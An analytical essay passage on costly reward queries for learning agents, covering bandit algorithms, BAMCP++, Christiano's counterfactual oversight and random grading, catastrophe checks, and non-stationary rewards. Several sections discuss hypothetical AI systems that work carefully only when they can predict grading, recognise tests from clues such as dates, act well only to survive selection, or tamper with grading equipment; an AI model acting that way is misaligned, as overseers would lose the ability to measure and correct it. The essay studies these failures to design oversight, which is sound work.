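*Beyond Optimism* makes a related point about an agent with a button-operated monitor. The agent has to turn the monitor on and lose reward to learn that the best policy leaves it off, so an agent that always takes the action that looks best will never learn this.

The bandit algorithms in the previous section avoid the problem by deciding separately which action to take and whether to query. They often use optimistic estimates to choose an action, but they decide whether to query based on the width of a confidence interval or a limit on future regret.

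### Planning for what a query will teach

The more ambitious remedy is to let the agent account for what it will learn when it plans. Schulze and Evans do this by adding the agent's beliefs to its description of the state. Taking an action with a query then leads to a different state than taking it without one, because the agent knows more afterwards. If that knowledge lets the agent earn more than c in extra reward, querying has the higher value.

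There are far too many combinations of states and beliefs to evaluate them all, so Schulze and Evans began with BAMCP, an existing planning algorithm that samples them. Before each real action, BAMCP draws a possible environment from the agent's beliefs and simulates acting in it. It repeats this many times and builds a tree of actions and observations, spending more simulations on branches that look promising. When a simulation runs beyond the tree, a simple learner called a Q-learner picks the remaining actions, which make up the *rollout*.

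BAMCP should find the optimal policy if it runs enough simulations, but in practice it queried far too little. Schulze and Evans attribute this to a vicious circle. The Q-learner can learn about rewards only if the agent makes real queries, and the agent makes real queries only if simulated queries lead to higher rewards. Simulated queries lead to higher rewards only if the rollout uses what they reveal, and a rollout guided by an untrained Q-learner doesn't. Even if one option gives a high reward ten times out of ten in a simulation, the rollout is just as likely to choose the other option next.

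BAMCP++, the improved version, makes two changes. First, it runs several rollouts from the edge of the tree before deciding which branches to extend, so that a few unlucky simulations don't rule out querying. Second, it gives each simulation its own Q-learner, which starts as a copy of the real one and keeps learning from the rewards that simulated queries reveal. Each simulation runs through repeated episodes of the same imagined environment, so an early query can improve later choices, and the simulated total includes that benefit.

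Schulze and Evans first ran both versions, with 200,000 simulations, on their bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5. Over 40 rounds, always choosing the better option would earn 32 points on average, and choosing at random would earn 20. For horizons longer than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ earned nearly as much as an agent that queries three times and then always chooses correctly, which would earn about 30.5 points over 40 rounds. The original BAMCP earned closer to what random choice would. It almost never queried when the horizon was 30 rounds and rarely did at 50.

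At shorter horizons, BAMCP++ also queried too little. With 15 rounds, it still wrongly rated not querying as better after 100,000 simulations. A query is worthwhile over such a short run only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures that begin with a query contain mistakes. The original BAMCP had similar trouble in an ordinary task with no query costs, where the agent had to follow a long loop to reach the better reward. This suggests that the difficulty is in planning for any early loss that brings a benefit only later.

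BAMCP++ also queried in the right places. In a version of Late Fork with two unavoidable steps and 20 episodes, it never queried the unavoidable steps and sometimes queried at the fork, as the optimal agent would.

On 25 random tasks, each with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ averaged a return of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for First-N, a simpler rule, and 48.5 for the adapted mind-changing cost heuristic. BAMCP++ made no more queries than First-N, so it probably chose them better. However, its initial beliefs matched the distribution from which Schulze and Evans drew the tasks, an advantage that a real agent may lack.

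In the two fork environments, BAMCP++ did better than First-N over 30 episodes but worse over 50. A perfect agent that never queried would earn 30 points over 30 episodes and 50 points over 50.

| Environment | BAMCP++, 30 episodes | First-N, 30 episodes | BAMCP++, 50 episodes | First-N, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork, length 4 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| Late Fork, length 5 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 43.5 | 45.2 |
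| Early Fork, length 4 | 25.9 | 24.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Early Fork, length 5 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 32.9 | 42.9 |

Schulze and Evans attribute the reversal to the amount of planning required. Fifty episodes of the longer Early Fork contain 250 steps, but BAMCP++ ran the same number of simulations per step as in the smaller tasks, so it explored a much smaller share of the possible futures.

First-N performs best at 50 episodes even in Late Fork, where some of its queries are bound to be useless. Those queries do little harm because First-N makes them only once. Querying four unavoidable steps once each wastes 2 points at a query cost of 0.5, whether the task lasts 30 episodes or 50. A rule that checked a fixed share of all steps would keep wasting queries throughout the task. First-N also needs no estimate of a query's value, so an overseer could apply it just by counting the agent's actions.

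The tests suited First-N, though. Schulze and Evans had tuned N on similar tasks, and every reward was 0 or 1, so no action needed vastly more queries than another. If some actions had much noisier rewards than others, an optimal agent would query those actions many more times, and a single value of N would work badly.

Tucker and colleagues later repeated the two-option test with several algorithms that need less computation. The original mind-changing cost heuristic did better than BAMCP++, and it also did well at horizons below 15 rounds, where BAMCP++ had performed no better than chance. The other algorithms did worse than chance with their usual settings. For example, the preset-number rule's formula gives more than 40 queries for 40 rounds, so the agent queries every round and loses 0.5 each time. Even if it always chose the better option, it would net 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5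 for choosing at random and never querying. With different settings, that rule and the selective one performed about as well as BAMCP++ and the heuristic, or better.

An agent can ask about its reward too often or too rarely, and the right method for deciding when to ask depends on the task. The mind-changing cost heuristic did best in this simple bandit but worst on the random tasks. Asking too often is easier to correct, because the overseer sees how much the agent asks and the agent gets plenty of rewards to learn from. When the agent asks too rarely, neither of them gets much evidence that anything is wrong.

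### Implications for large models

None of these experiments used a language model, and the methods don't carry over directly. BAMCP++ needed 200,000 simulations to plan in tasks with five states, each with a reward that could be 0 or 1. First-N relies on situations repeating, but a language model rarely gets exactly the same request twice. If every new request counted as a new situation, First-N would query all of them.

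A large model therefore has to use the rewards it has seen to predict those it hasn't. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies this problem for agents that can't always observe their rewards, and notes that a reward model has limited use if the agent must first observe the reward for every combination of state and action. But once the agent generalises, the value of a query also depends on what the observed reward reveals about other situations. The selective algorithm that Tucker and colleagues ran on the Yahoo data could calculate this value because it assumed that rewards depended linearly on a few dozen known features. A language model has no equally simple formula for its uncertainty.

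Subtracting c from the model's score for each request and relying on training to teach it when to ask would probably fail too. Suppose the law firm's assistant can request a grade for any memo, and training scores each memo separately. A request lowers that memo's score by c. The grade improves the model, so later memos score higher, but training doesn't credit those gains to the request. The model would learn to stop asking, as the temporal-difference learner did.

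The designer could instead train the assistant on long runs of memos, let it remember earlier grades, and score each run as a whole. The benefit of an early grade would then count towards the same total as its cost, much as it does in BAMCP++'s simulations. This would be expensive, since each run would provide only one score for many memos, and the designer would need every memo's true reward to calculate it.

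An easier approach is to add a separate rule that requests a grade when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, as the bandit algorithms do. Tucker and colleagues suggest chatbots as one use for selective querying, because a chatbot has to answer immediately but only a person can judge the quality of the answer. The designer would write the rule, and the model would supply the uncertainty estimate. The rule would find the useful queries only if that estimate was accurate. If the model were confident in its wrong answers, the rule would not request grades for the answers that most needed them.

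## The case for queries set by the overseer

A rule outside the agent can catch mistakes that the agent makes with confidence. Christiano's case for such a rule starts from ordinary practice in machine learning, where developers train a system on examples labeled by people and then deploy it. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he describes two ways this can fail. The task may change until the old examples no longer represent it, or the system may have learned a coincidence that held only in its training examples. His remedy, counterfactual oversight, is to keep training the system while it is in use, on a random subset of its actual decisions.

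### Why graded and ungraded work should match

In the law firm, the lawyer would grade memos that go to clients. If she graded practice memos instead, the assistant might do well on those and badly on client work. She would also wait until a memo was finished before deciding at random whether to grade it. If she decided earlier, a note in the file or a longer deadline might reveal her decision. The assistant must also be unable to predict the decision from anything it can observe.

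Suppose each memo has a 1 in 25 chance of being graded, whatever the assistant knows while writing it. The assistant then has no basis for treating graded memos differently from the rest. If 10% of all its memos are poor, on average 10% of the graded ones will be poor too. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on the graded cases must also behave well on the others.

The conclusion doesn't hold if the lawyer grades every 25th memo. The assistant could keep count and write memos worth 8 when a grade is due and 5 the rest of the time. The lawyer would see an average of 8, while the true average was 5.12. If the lawyer picks memos at random, the assistant can average 8 on the graded ones only by working to that standard throughout, apart from luck. If grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, luck will usually move the average of 40 random grades no more than about 0.6 points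 from the average for all 1,000 memos.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano's coin-toss scheme, from *Human in counterfactual loop*, relies on the same unpredictability. The system consults a person only if a coin lands heads, with a probability of perhaps 0.001%, and otherwise acts on a prediction of what she would have said. If the system can't predict the coin, predicting what she would have said in a conversation that never took place reduces to predicting what she will say given that the coin lands heads. Every consultation supplies a real answer against which to test that prediction.

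A thousand machines that each made 1,000 decisions a day would together need about ten consultations a day. One person could handle these and spend an hour on a decision that a machine made in a second. Since the answer can arrive long after the decision, Christiano suggests that a group, or in the extreme case a whole democracy, could take that person's place.

Christiano gives two reasons why the probability of consulting the overseer can't fall to zero. One is that people need practice. At a firm that produces 1,000 memos a year, a probability of 0.001% means one consultation a century. Christiano uses that interval as an example and says the overseer may have forgotten what she is supposed to do. He considers the need for practice a very weak requirement, though, because one person can stay in practice by overseeing many machines.

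The other reason is that the system needs data. A sophisticated system could learn much of what it needs indirectly. If it hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can work out that the overseer would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak system may be able to predict her judgements only by consulting her regularly, although many similar systems could share the answers.

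Both reasons are compatible with a very low rate of queries once a system is capable. Christiano says that a strong enough predictor might need no consultations if it could work out what a person trained for the job would say, but his proposal conservatively assumes that they have to take place.

### Many queries first, then a fixed probability

ALBA is Christiano's plan for training a series of increasingly capable AI systems, each overseen with help from the one before. A new system can't learn much from one query in 100,000 decisions, so ALBA starts with many queries and then keeps the probability of a query fixed forever.

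At the law firm, the lawyer could grade the first 40 memos, 20 narrow and 20 wide, and then give each of the other 960 a 2% chance of a grade. The first 40 would go exactly as they would under a front-loaded schedule. She would then grade an average of 19.2 more memos. At 5 points each, these would raise the assistant's regret by 96 points, from 220 to 316.

If the average grades never change, those 96 points don't improve decisions, for the same reasons that the optimal agent stops asking. But if wide memos became worse halfway through, an assistant that had stopped asking would get no evidence of it, while the lawyer would expect to grade about ten memos from the second half.

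The number of later queries grows in proportion to the horizon, while the early burst grows more slowly, so the total on a long run depends mostly on the fixed rate. For a million memos at a query cost of 5, the worst-case formula gives about 3,400 early queries, ignoring constant factors. Querying on each remaining memo with a 2% chance would add nearly 20,000.

Christiano has a more speculative reason for never stopping. In *Handling adversarial errors*, he imagines a model that performs well in training only because doing so lets it survive the selection process. The model may begin to pursue something else once selection stops. As long as selection continues, each badly graded lapse makes the model less likely to survive in its current form. He calls the scenario outlandish and says he doesn't know whether anything like it could happen.

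### A sample the agent did not choose

The lawyer can also use random grades to estimate how good the memos are overall, even if the assistant learns nothing from them. She can't do this reliably with the grades the assistant requests. Suppose half the memos concern contracts and average 8, and half concern tax and average 5, so the true average is 6.5. An assistant that is unsure only about tax will request only tax grades, and the lawyer will see an average of 5. If it is unsure only about contracts, she will see 8. Either set of requests could be a sensible way to learn, but she couldn't use either to judge the assistant's work as a whole.

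The lawyer can correct for uneven selection if she knows each memo's chance of being graded. Suppose a lottery run outside the assistant gives each tax memo a 10% chance of a grade and each contract memo a 2% chance. From 500 memos of each kind, she expects 50 tax grades and 10 contract grades. She then counts every tax grade ten times and every contract grade 50 times, which brings the expected average back to 6.5. This weighting is a standard technique in survey sampling.

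The overseer could let the assistant influence the odds that a memo is graded and still get an unbiased measure, as long as she records those odds and none of them is zero. Weighting can't make up for a kind of memo that never gets a grade. A query floor, such as a 2% minimum chance that any memo gets a random grade, prevents that gap and lets the assistant request extra grades for tax memos without leaving contracts unmeasured.

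### Rare disasters

A random sample measures common failures much better than rare ones. If the lawyer found no serious errors in 40 memos, she still couldn't rule out that 7% of all memos contain one, because a 7% rate would produce a clean sample about one time in 20.

Suppose one memo in 10,000 contains an error that would ruin a client. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 memos is about 9.5%. If each memo has a 4% chance of being graded, the chance that the lawyer grades one with such an error is only about 0.4%, and by then the memo has already gone out. Graded and ungraded memos have the same expected failure rate, as Christiano's argument requires, but this does little to protect the client.

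Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) deals with this problem separately. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, a judge can say whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, but there is no time to consult the judge before a real action. The judge can also assess invented records, so the search for catastrophes can begin before the agent acts in the world.

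One way to conduct that search is adversarial training. A second AI system plays the environment and tries to lead the agent into a catastrophic action. If it succeeds, the record goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and the game starts again. The agent takes on a real episode only after its opponent has failed a set number of times in a row. Designers would use an opponent because searching every possible environment would take far too long, but the opponent may miss some disasters. Christiano says the method has serious problems and can't work on its own, but designers could probably combine it with others.

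The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a similar division of labour. It assumes a detector for catastrophic actions that is practical to run during training but not on every output afterwards, and studies how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe on a given distribution of inputs. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* keeps checks during use but gives the learner much more help than a random draw does. The learner receives estimates of how often it should check, which are too high but not extremely so, and at least one option carries no risk of catastrophe. To provide such estimates, the law firm would need to know in advance roughly which memos were dangerous.

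### Harm done before a grade arrives

Less serious mistakes can also do a lot of damage if the system repeats them until a bad grade corrects it. Christiano calculates in *Handling adversarial errors* that when people grade a random 1% of decisions, the learner makes an average of 99 bad decisions without feedback for each one that is graded. Ten graded mistakes therefore mean an average of 1,000 bad decisions. At the law firm's rate of 4%, an average of 24 bad memos would go out before the lawyer graded one. With a consultation probability of 0.001%, the average would be 99,999.

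Random checks can be slower still when they examine only one part of a long chain of reasoning. Christiano imagines asking an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and sees whether the three answers agree. She then picks one half at random, splits it again, and continues until one number remains, which she can check by hand.

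If the system would pass every check the overseer could make, down to checks on single numbers, all its answers must be right. But suppose its only mistake is treating 1 as prime. Its final answer is wrong, but its answers at every stage are consistent with one another, so only a check that reaches the number 1 would expose the mistake. That happens once in 8,000 attempts, so the system would give the wrong answer about 8,000 times on average before the mistake was found.

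Christiano thinks this delay is probably the biggest reason to check a substantial share of decisions, but he also looks for a better way to choose them than picking at random. In *Handling errors with arguments*, a system called Alice proposes each action for a robot, and a second system, Bob, can challenge it before the robot acts. If Bob lets the proposal pass, he scores 0. If he challenges it, he and Alice argue their cases to a person, Hugh. Bob scores 1 if he convinces Hugh that the proposal is bad, and −1 if Alice successfully defends it.

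Bob's challenges are still partly random, but the more confident he is of winning, the more likely he is to challenge an action. Christiano compares this to active learning. Challenges give the overseer some of the efficiency of agent-chosen queries without letting the system under review choose them. Because Bob challenges an action before the robot takes it, a challenge can also prevent harm rather than just record it.

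The arrangement saves Hugh's time but uses far more computing, because Bob has to examine every decision. To guard against Bob's errors, Christiano would run him several times on each decision, perhaps 20, and he thinks even a smaller number would probably slow the system down unacceptably. Bob could do less work by checking every proposal only for immediate, irreversible damage and evaluating the quality of a small random sample in detail. Random grading would then apply mainly to mistakes that people can still correct.

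### Selection that the agent can predict

Even if an overseer checks at the right rate, the agent may be able to predict which work she will check. Suppose the lawyer is in the office only on Fridays and grades each Friday memo with 20% probability. If the firm produces the same number of memos on each of five working days, she grades 4% overall, as before. But an assistant that knows what day it is can work carefully only on Fridays, and her grades would give her no information about the other four days.

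A similar problem arises when the overseer isn't available while the system is working. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano considers a system that people train every morning and leave unsupervised for the rest of the day. Its training cases all come from earlier days, so the system can tell from the date alone that a new case isn't one of them. The date is a simple example of the kind of clue that could let a language model recognise a test.

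Christiano first suggests a second system that learns to tell training cases from real ones. It would stop the main system and warn the user whenever it was more than 99% sure that a case was real. But it would then stop the main system whenever a calendar was visible. He next suggests training another system to invent realistic cases for the coming day, so that people can label them in advance. He says the scheme isn't very good and shows only that there is no theoretical barrier to solving the problem. He also concedes that counterfactual oversight needs frequent checks for the system to respond quickly when its situation changes.

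### Graders who make mistakes

Even with perfect random selection, we can infer only that ungraded memos would have received similar *grades*. If the lawyer overrates confident writing, the assistant will learn to sound confident in every memo. A larger sample would measure her opinion more precisely without making it more accurate. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano notes that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. He proposes that people and AI systems judge together, as a team more competent than the system they are assessing.

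If people prepare the correct answer without seeing the system's own, the system can't influence the answer used to score it, which removes one source of error. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) recommends this for a question-answering system whose training episodes are selected at random. The lawyer could do this for a factual question by writing her answer first, but she can't grade a finished memo without reading it.

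Dai initially thought that this separation, with a simple automatic comparison of the two answers, would prevent a system from manipulating its score, but he changed his mind during the discussion that followed. One system might try to give accurate answers while another tried to make the grading equipment record a good score. Until the second tampered with the equipment, the two would behave identically in every graded episode, so no one could tell them apart by their grades alone.

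Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised further doubts about replacing a person with predictions of her answers. Christiano had claimed that such a system would fail catastrophically only if it predicted inaccurately or if it would also have failed when given real instructions. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this, provided that the predictions were accurate and not merely reasonable given the evidence. He also warned that someone who hasn't seen the last 99 questions may answer the next one differently from someone who has.

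Yudkowsky's example of a reasonable but wrong prediction is a row of ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI system can't. The first nine hold red balls, and she says "red" for each, so the system predicts that she will say "red" again. The tenth holds white balls. The mistake is obvious to her, but the system couldn't have detected it from her earlier answers. Yudkowsky considers cases like this the reason to keep people involved in the actual decisions.

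Small errors in prediction can also accumulate. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising an important objection in each round, independently of the other rounds. The best guess for any single round is that she will say nothing, which is right 99% of the time. Over 100 rounds, there is a 63% chance that she would have objected at least once, but a system that always acts on the best guess never receives the objection. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice how unlikely such a long silence was. He thought a system with only partial knowledge of the person might still make this mistake, especially if the situation deteriorated gradually, with no final round at which the objection was due.

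### How much of the scheme is needed

Christiano doesn't think most systems need the full scheme. In ordinary use, he expects developers to keep collecting training data, make it resemble the real work as closely as they can, and handle any remaining problems in the easiest way. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose which cases to label.

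He values the scheme mainly as a test of whether supervised training could control much more powerful systems. If random grading of real decisions can handle changing tasks and misleading coincidences with reasonable overhead, then neither problem is a fundamental obstacle, and people can look for more efficient solutions. If a law firm's assistant doesn't try to predict its grades, the firm could get much of the benefit by deciding at random whether to grade each memo after it goes out. It would still need a separate check before sending any memo whose errors must be caught in advance.

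## When rewards change after the agent has stopped asking

The proof that an optimal agent asks early and then stops assumes that average rewards are fixed, as Krueger and colleagues specify in their definition of the problem. If those averages can change, the agent's information gets worse each time it skips a query, because the last reward it saw is one round older and a little less likely to reflect what the option gives now.

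The exchange argument fails for the same reason. If the agent moves a query of option B from round 90 to round 10, it learns B's reward in round 10, which may have changed by round 90.

### An option that flips

Take the earlier example with a safe option that always gives 0.5 and an unknown one that gives 0 or 1. Suppose now that the unknown option switches between 0 and 1 with a probability of 0.01 in each round, so that it keeps the same value for 100 rounds on average. Suppose also that a query costs 1 point. (The numbers are again invented.)

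If the agent has just seen a reward of 1, the chance that the option still gives 1 after k more rounds is (1 + 0.98^k)/2. That is 99% after one round, 80% after 26 and 57% after 100, which is only slightly better than guessing.

A new query becomes more valuable as the last answer gets older. Suppose the agent has a long run ahead and can make only one more query. Compared with relying on an answer that is k rounds old, the query adds an average of 12.25 × (1 − 0.98^k) points of later reward. This gain is about 0.25 after one round, well below the query cost. It passes 1 after five rounds and reaches 5 after 26 rounds and 10.6 after 100. In the original example, a second query was worth nothing however long the agent waited.

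Now let the agent query every m rounds. Between queries it chooses the unknown option if the last answer was 1 and the safe option if it was 0. It has to choose the unknown option in order to query it, and this gives 0.5 on average, the same as the safe option. Half the answers are 1s, and k rounds after a 1 the agent expects 0.98^k/2 more than the safe option would give. Adding this up over the m − 1 rounds between queries and subtracting the query cost gives

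gain per round over the safe option = [12.25 × (1 − 0.98^(m−1)) − 1] / m

| Rounds between queries | Gain per round | Gain over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.010 | −10 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 104 |
| 26 | 0.148 | 148 |
| 50 | 0.134 | 134 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 96 |
| One query, in round 1 | 0.011 | 11 |

The best interval is 26 rounds, but any interval from 18 to 40 rounds achieves a gain within 5% of the maximum. At the query cost of 5 used earlier, the best interval would be about 71 rounds and the gain about 60 points.

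Querying every 26 rounds takes about 38 queries per 1,000 rounds. An agent that made all 38 in the first 38 rounds would finish about 26 points behind one that never queried. It would lose 38 points by querying and gain only about 12 from the last answer before that answer became outdated.

Even with the best schedule, regret grows steadily. Dynamic regret compares the agent with one that always takes the best action at each moment, which here would gain 0.25 a round. Counting query costs, the agent that asks every 26 rounds falls short of this by about 0.1 a round, or 102 points over 1,000 rounds and ten times as many over 10,000. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) finds that regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds in a related model with abrupt changes, and explains that what the agent has to learn keeps changing. With fixed rewards, worst-case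 regret grew only as n^(2/3), because the agent could eventually finish learning.

### A wrong assumption about change

An agent that assumes rewards don't change asks in round 1 and expects that one answer to gain it about 249 points over 1,000 rounds, but it gains about 11. If the answer was 1, it chooses the unknown option in all the remaining rounds, although the option gives 0 in nearly half of them. If the answer was 0, it stays with the safe option and misses every later 1. The unknown option's reward flips about ten times during the run, but the agent remains certain that it hasn't changed. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) points out that an agent in a long stretch without queries may be unable to check whether rewards have shifted.

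An agent whose model includes the right rate of change doesn't need a rule to make it query, because its confidence falls as its last answer ages, and it queries once its confidence is low enough. Querying after a 0 means leaving the safe option for one that probably still gives 0, so the agent does best to wait about 29 rounds after a 0 but only about 24 after a 1. Varying the wait this way gains only 0.3 points per 1,000 rounds over a fixed interval. In this example, having the rate of change roughly right matters much more than whether the agent or a fixed schedule decides when to query.

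So the agent fails because it is misspecified (its model of the world leaves out something true), not because it is allowed to choose its queries.

A modest doubt about whether the option is fixed is enough to keep the agent from stopping permanently after one answer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the option never changes and a 10% chance that it flips at the rate above. After it sees a 1, another query is worth a tenth of the earlier figures, which exceeds the query cost after 84 rounds. The true value is higher, since a surprising answer would also give the agent a reason to keep checking. If the answers stayed the same, the agent would grow more confident that the option was fixed and might reasonably stop.

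The agent can also be wrong in the other direction. The table shows the results when an agent picks the best interval for the rate it assumes, but the true rate is 0.01.

| Flip rate the agent assumes | Rounds between queries | Gain over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks once | 11 |
| 0.001 | 74 | 114 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 138 |
| 0.1 or more | Never asks | 0 |

An agent that assumes the option flips five times as often as it really does asks too often and loses about 10 points. One that assumes a rate ten times too high never asks, because if the option really flipped that often, each answer would be out of date before the agent had regained the points it lost by asking. Biologists have studied the same question in animals that choose between a constant source of food and a varying one. *Interruptions to foraging and learning in a changing environment* (1999) notes that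 whether an animal benefits from tracking the varying source depends on many factors, including how often something interrupts its feeding.

### How people and pigeons handle the problem

Psychologists study almost the same choice with a task called "observe or bet". On each trial, one of two lights comes on. The player can observe, which means seeing which light comes on but earning nothing, or bet, which means winning or losing a point but not seeing the result until the end.

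In *Information versus reward in a changing world*, Navarro and Newell (2014) simulated two players that watched lights until they were 75% confident and then bet. The player that assumed the lights' behaviour never changed didn't watch again once it had started betting. The other, which assumed a 5% chance of change on every trial, lost confidence while it was betting and went back to watching.

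| Player's assumption | Score when nothing changed | Score when the lights changed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29 | −11 |
| 5% chance of change per trial | 21 | 15 |

Players lost 8 points by wrongly expecting change and 26 by wrongly expecting stability. Each column comes from a single sequence of 50 trials, so the numbers are only illustrations. The players also watched whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level, without considering whether watching was worthwhile. A player that considered this might stop watching if it expected very rapid change, as the agent in the flipping example does.

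Navarro and Newell then gave the task to 108 people, who each played five games. In half of the design, the machines' bias never changed. In the other half it could reverse, and the instructions included a warning about this. People facing stable machines watched more in the first ten trials of a game and less afterwards, which is closer to a front-loaded schedule. Even so, the model that best fitted people's choices included more change than really occurred. Navarro and Newell suggest that overestimating change makes sense because underestimating it can be much more harmful.

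Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards found something similar in 1966, in the first experiment of this kind. According to *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation*, their participants watched more often when they falsely believed that the environment was changing.

The flipping example has a close counterpart in an experiment with pigeons. In *Tracking a fluctuating environment*, Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues (1988) put pigeons in a box with a feeding site at each end. One site gave food with a steady, middling probability, while the other's probability fluctuated at random between high and low. The pigeons tracked the changes and obtained nearly as much food as possible, although how often they sampled didn't match the optimal model in detail. A flat curve like the one in the flipping example would allow this, since quite different sampling intervals bring almost the same reward.

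### The trade-off when rewards are free to see

An agent can miss a change in rewards even when it doesn't have to query to see them. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) considers agents that see the reward of whatever option they choose. They can check another option only by choosing it, which usually means accepting a lower reward for that round. Zhang proves that an agent with low regret in a stable world must have high regret after a change.

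The proof uses a simple family of problems. One option always gives 0.5, and each of the others gives g less. Either this continues to the end, or at some moment one of the others jumps to 0.5 + g. The agent knows all of this except whether the jump will happen, when, and to which option. Write n for the number of rounds, a for the number of other options, and r for the regret the agent may incur if nothing changes. The lowest worst-case regret it can achieve if one option does improve is then, up to constant factors,

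the smaller of g × n and g × √(a × n) + g² × a × n / (r + g × a)

With one other option, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the first expression is 5,000, roughly what an agent loses if it never tries the other option and that option improves at the start. If the agent allows itself 10 units of regret in the stable world, the second expression is 50 + 238, or about 290. If it allows itself 50 units, the total falls to about 100. Beyond that, extra checking does little good, because the first term of the sum, 50, doesn't depend on r.

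A simple policy achieves this rate. In each round, the agent tries another option with a small fixed probability, and once it finds one that has improved, it stays with it. If the agent can lose 10 units to these tries in the example, the probability is 0.002. In a stable world, it makes about 20 tries and loses 0.5 on each. If the other option improves, the agent takes an average of 500 rounds to try it and loses 0.5 in each, or about 250 in total.

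No method can avoid this trade-off. Until the agent next tries the improved option, it sees exactly what it would have seen had nothing changed, so it behaves the same way. A tight limit on regret when rewards are stable allows only a few tries of that option, with long stretches between them in which a change can go unnoticed. The logarithmic number of queries that Merlis and colleagues achieved for fixed rewards would leave similar stretches. Zhang proves that, for a fixed reward gap and number of options, no policy can both keep regret to a power of the logarithm of n when rewards are stable and guarantee regret of √n, up to logarithmic factors, after any single change.

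Query costs worsen the trade-off. If seeing the other option's reward costs 1 point on top of the 0.5 the agent gives up, 10 units cover only about seven looks. The average wait after an improvement is then 1,500 rounds, and the loss is about 750. An agent with query costs can also miss a decline in the option it normally chooses, which Zhang's agent notices at once.

The exact trade-off holds only for this family, in which rewards have no noise and the agent knows what kind of change to look for. Zhang shows that it also holds if the improvement later ends, but the policy wouldn't work for a series of improvements. The lower limit on regret applies more widely, because a general-purpose agent might face one of these problems. Zhang credits the basic idea to older work. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proved an inverse relation of this kind for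 noisy rewards, and showed that no policy can guarantee regret of a lower order than √n when rewards may change.

### Old rewards that outweigh new ones

Ordering more queries doesn't help much if the agent treats old and new rewards alike. Suppose the law firm's assistant has 20 grades for wide memos, with an average of 7, while narrow memos average 6. Wide memos then get worse, and their new grades average 5. If the assistant averages every grade it has received, wide memos will still look better until it has seen more than 20 new grades for them. With a 2% chance of a grade for each memo, that would take about 1,000 wide memos.

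*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) exploits this weakness by constructing cases for a standard optimistic algorithm that uses its full history. The algorithm can keep ranking an option first after a change has made that option worse, even though it observes the reward of every option it chooses.

A common remedy is a sliding window, which discards all but the most recent rewards. Ghoorchian, Kortukov and Maghsudi (2023) use one in *Online Learning with Costly Features in Non-stationary Environments* for an agent that pays to see facts about its situation before it acts. They warn that an abrupt change may make what the agent has already learned obsolete, including information it paid for.

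If the law firm's assistant used only its last ten grades for wide memos, it would need six new grades before it switched, which would take about 300 memos. But because grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average of ten is uncertain by about 0.6 points, so noise alone would sometimes make the assistant switch. *Fooling Algorithms* proves that the standard sliding-window algorithm, which forgets old rewards in this way, has worse worst-case performance than the best possible algorithm, whatever the length of its window and even if rewards change only once.

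### Sudden changes, slow drift and new instructions

The flipping option changes suddenly. *Generalized non-stationary bandits* (2021) calls the standard model of such changes the switching bandit. In this model, average rewards stay constant between jumps. One query after a jump can reveal it if rewards have no noise, and a handful may be enough with noisy rewards if the jump is large.

Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden change but does less harm at first. Suppose wide memos start with an average of 7 and lose 0.002 points with each memo the firm produces. After 500 memos, their average equals that of narrow memos, and an assistant that keeps working widely loses about 250 points over the next 500. It would lose 500 points over the same period if the average instead fell suddenly from 7 to 5 after the first 500 memos. But at memo 750, the drifting average is only half a point below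 that of narrow memos. Even 16 grades from around that time would leave an uncertainty as large as that gap, and a 2% lottery would have produced only about five grades since the averages were equal.

Rewards can also change because the agent keeps choosing the same option. *Skilled Bandits* (Hotaling, Navarro and Newell, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose among four skills, and practising a skill raised its later rewards. In one version, two skills looked almost the same for the first ten choices, and then one stopped improving. Participants often preferred the one that stopped. Even a careful comparison at the start couldn't have distinguished the two, so a front-loaded schedule wouldn't have helped.

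New instructions are a different case, because the overseer makes the change and knows when it happens. If the senior lawyer decides that memos should fit on one page, she can tell the assistant and grade a new batch straight away, without random checks. The danger is that the firm will keep using the old grades, which now measure the wrong thing, or a reward model trained on them, which would still favour long memos. A model that assumes a constant chance of change describes this case badly, because the timing isn't random to the lawyer.

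### Who knows the rate of change

Zhang shows that a policy that isn't given the amount of reward variation in advance must sometimes incur more regret than policies with that information can achieve. In the worst case, the ratio of its regret to theirs grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making the run 16 times as long doubles this lower limit.

The agent can estimate how often the reward changes only if it keeps asking. In the flipping example, an agent that asks every 26 rounds will find that about one answer in five differs from the one before. After 1,000 rounds it will have seen about eight reversals, enough for a rough estimate. An agent that asked only once has no second answer to compare with the first, so it has to rely on whatever rate its designer assumed.

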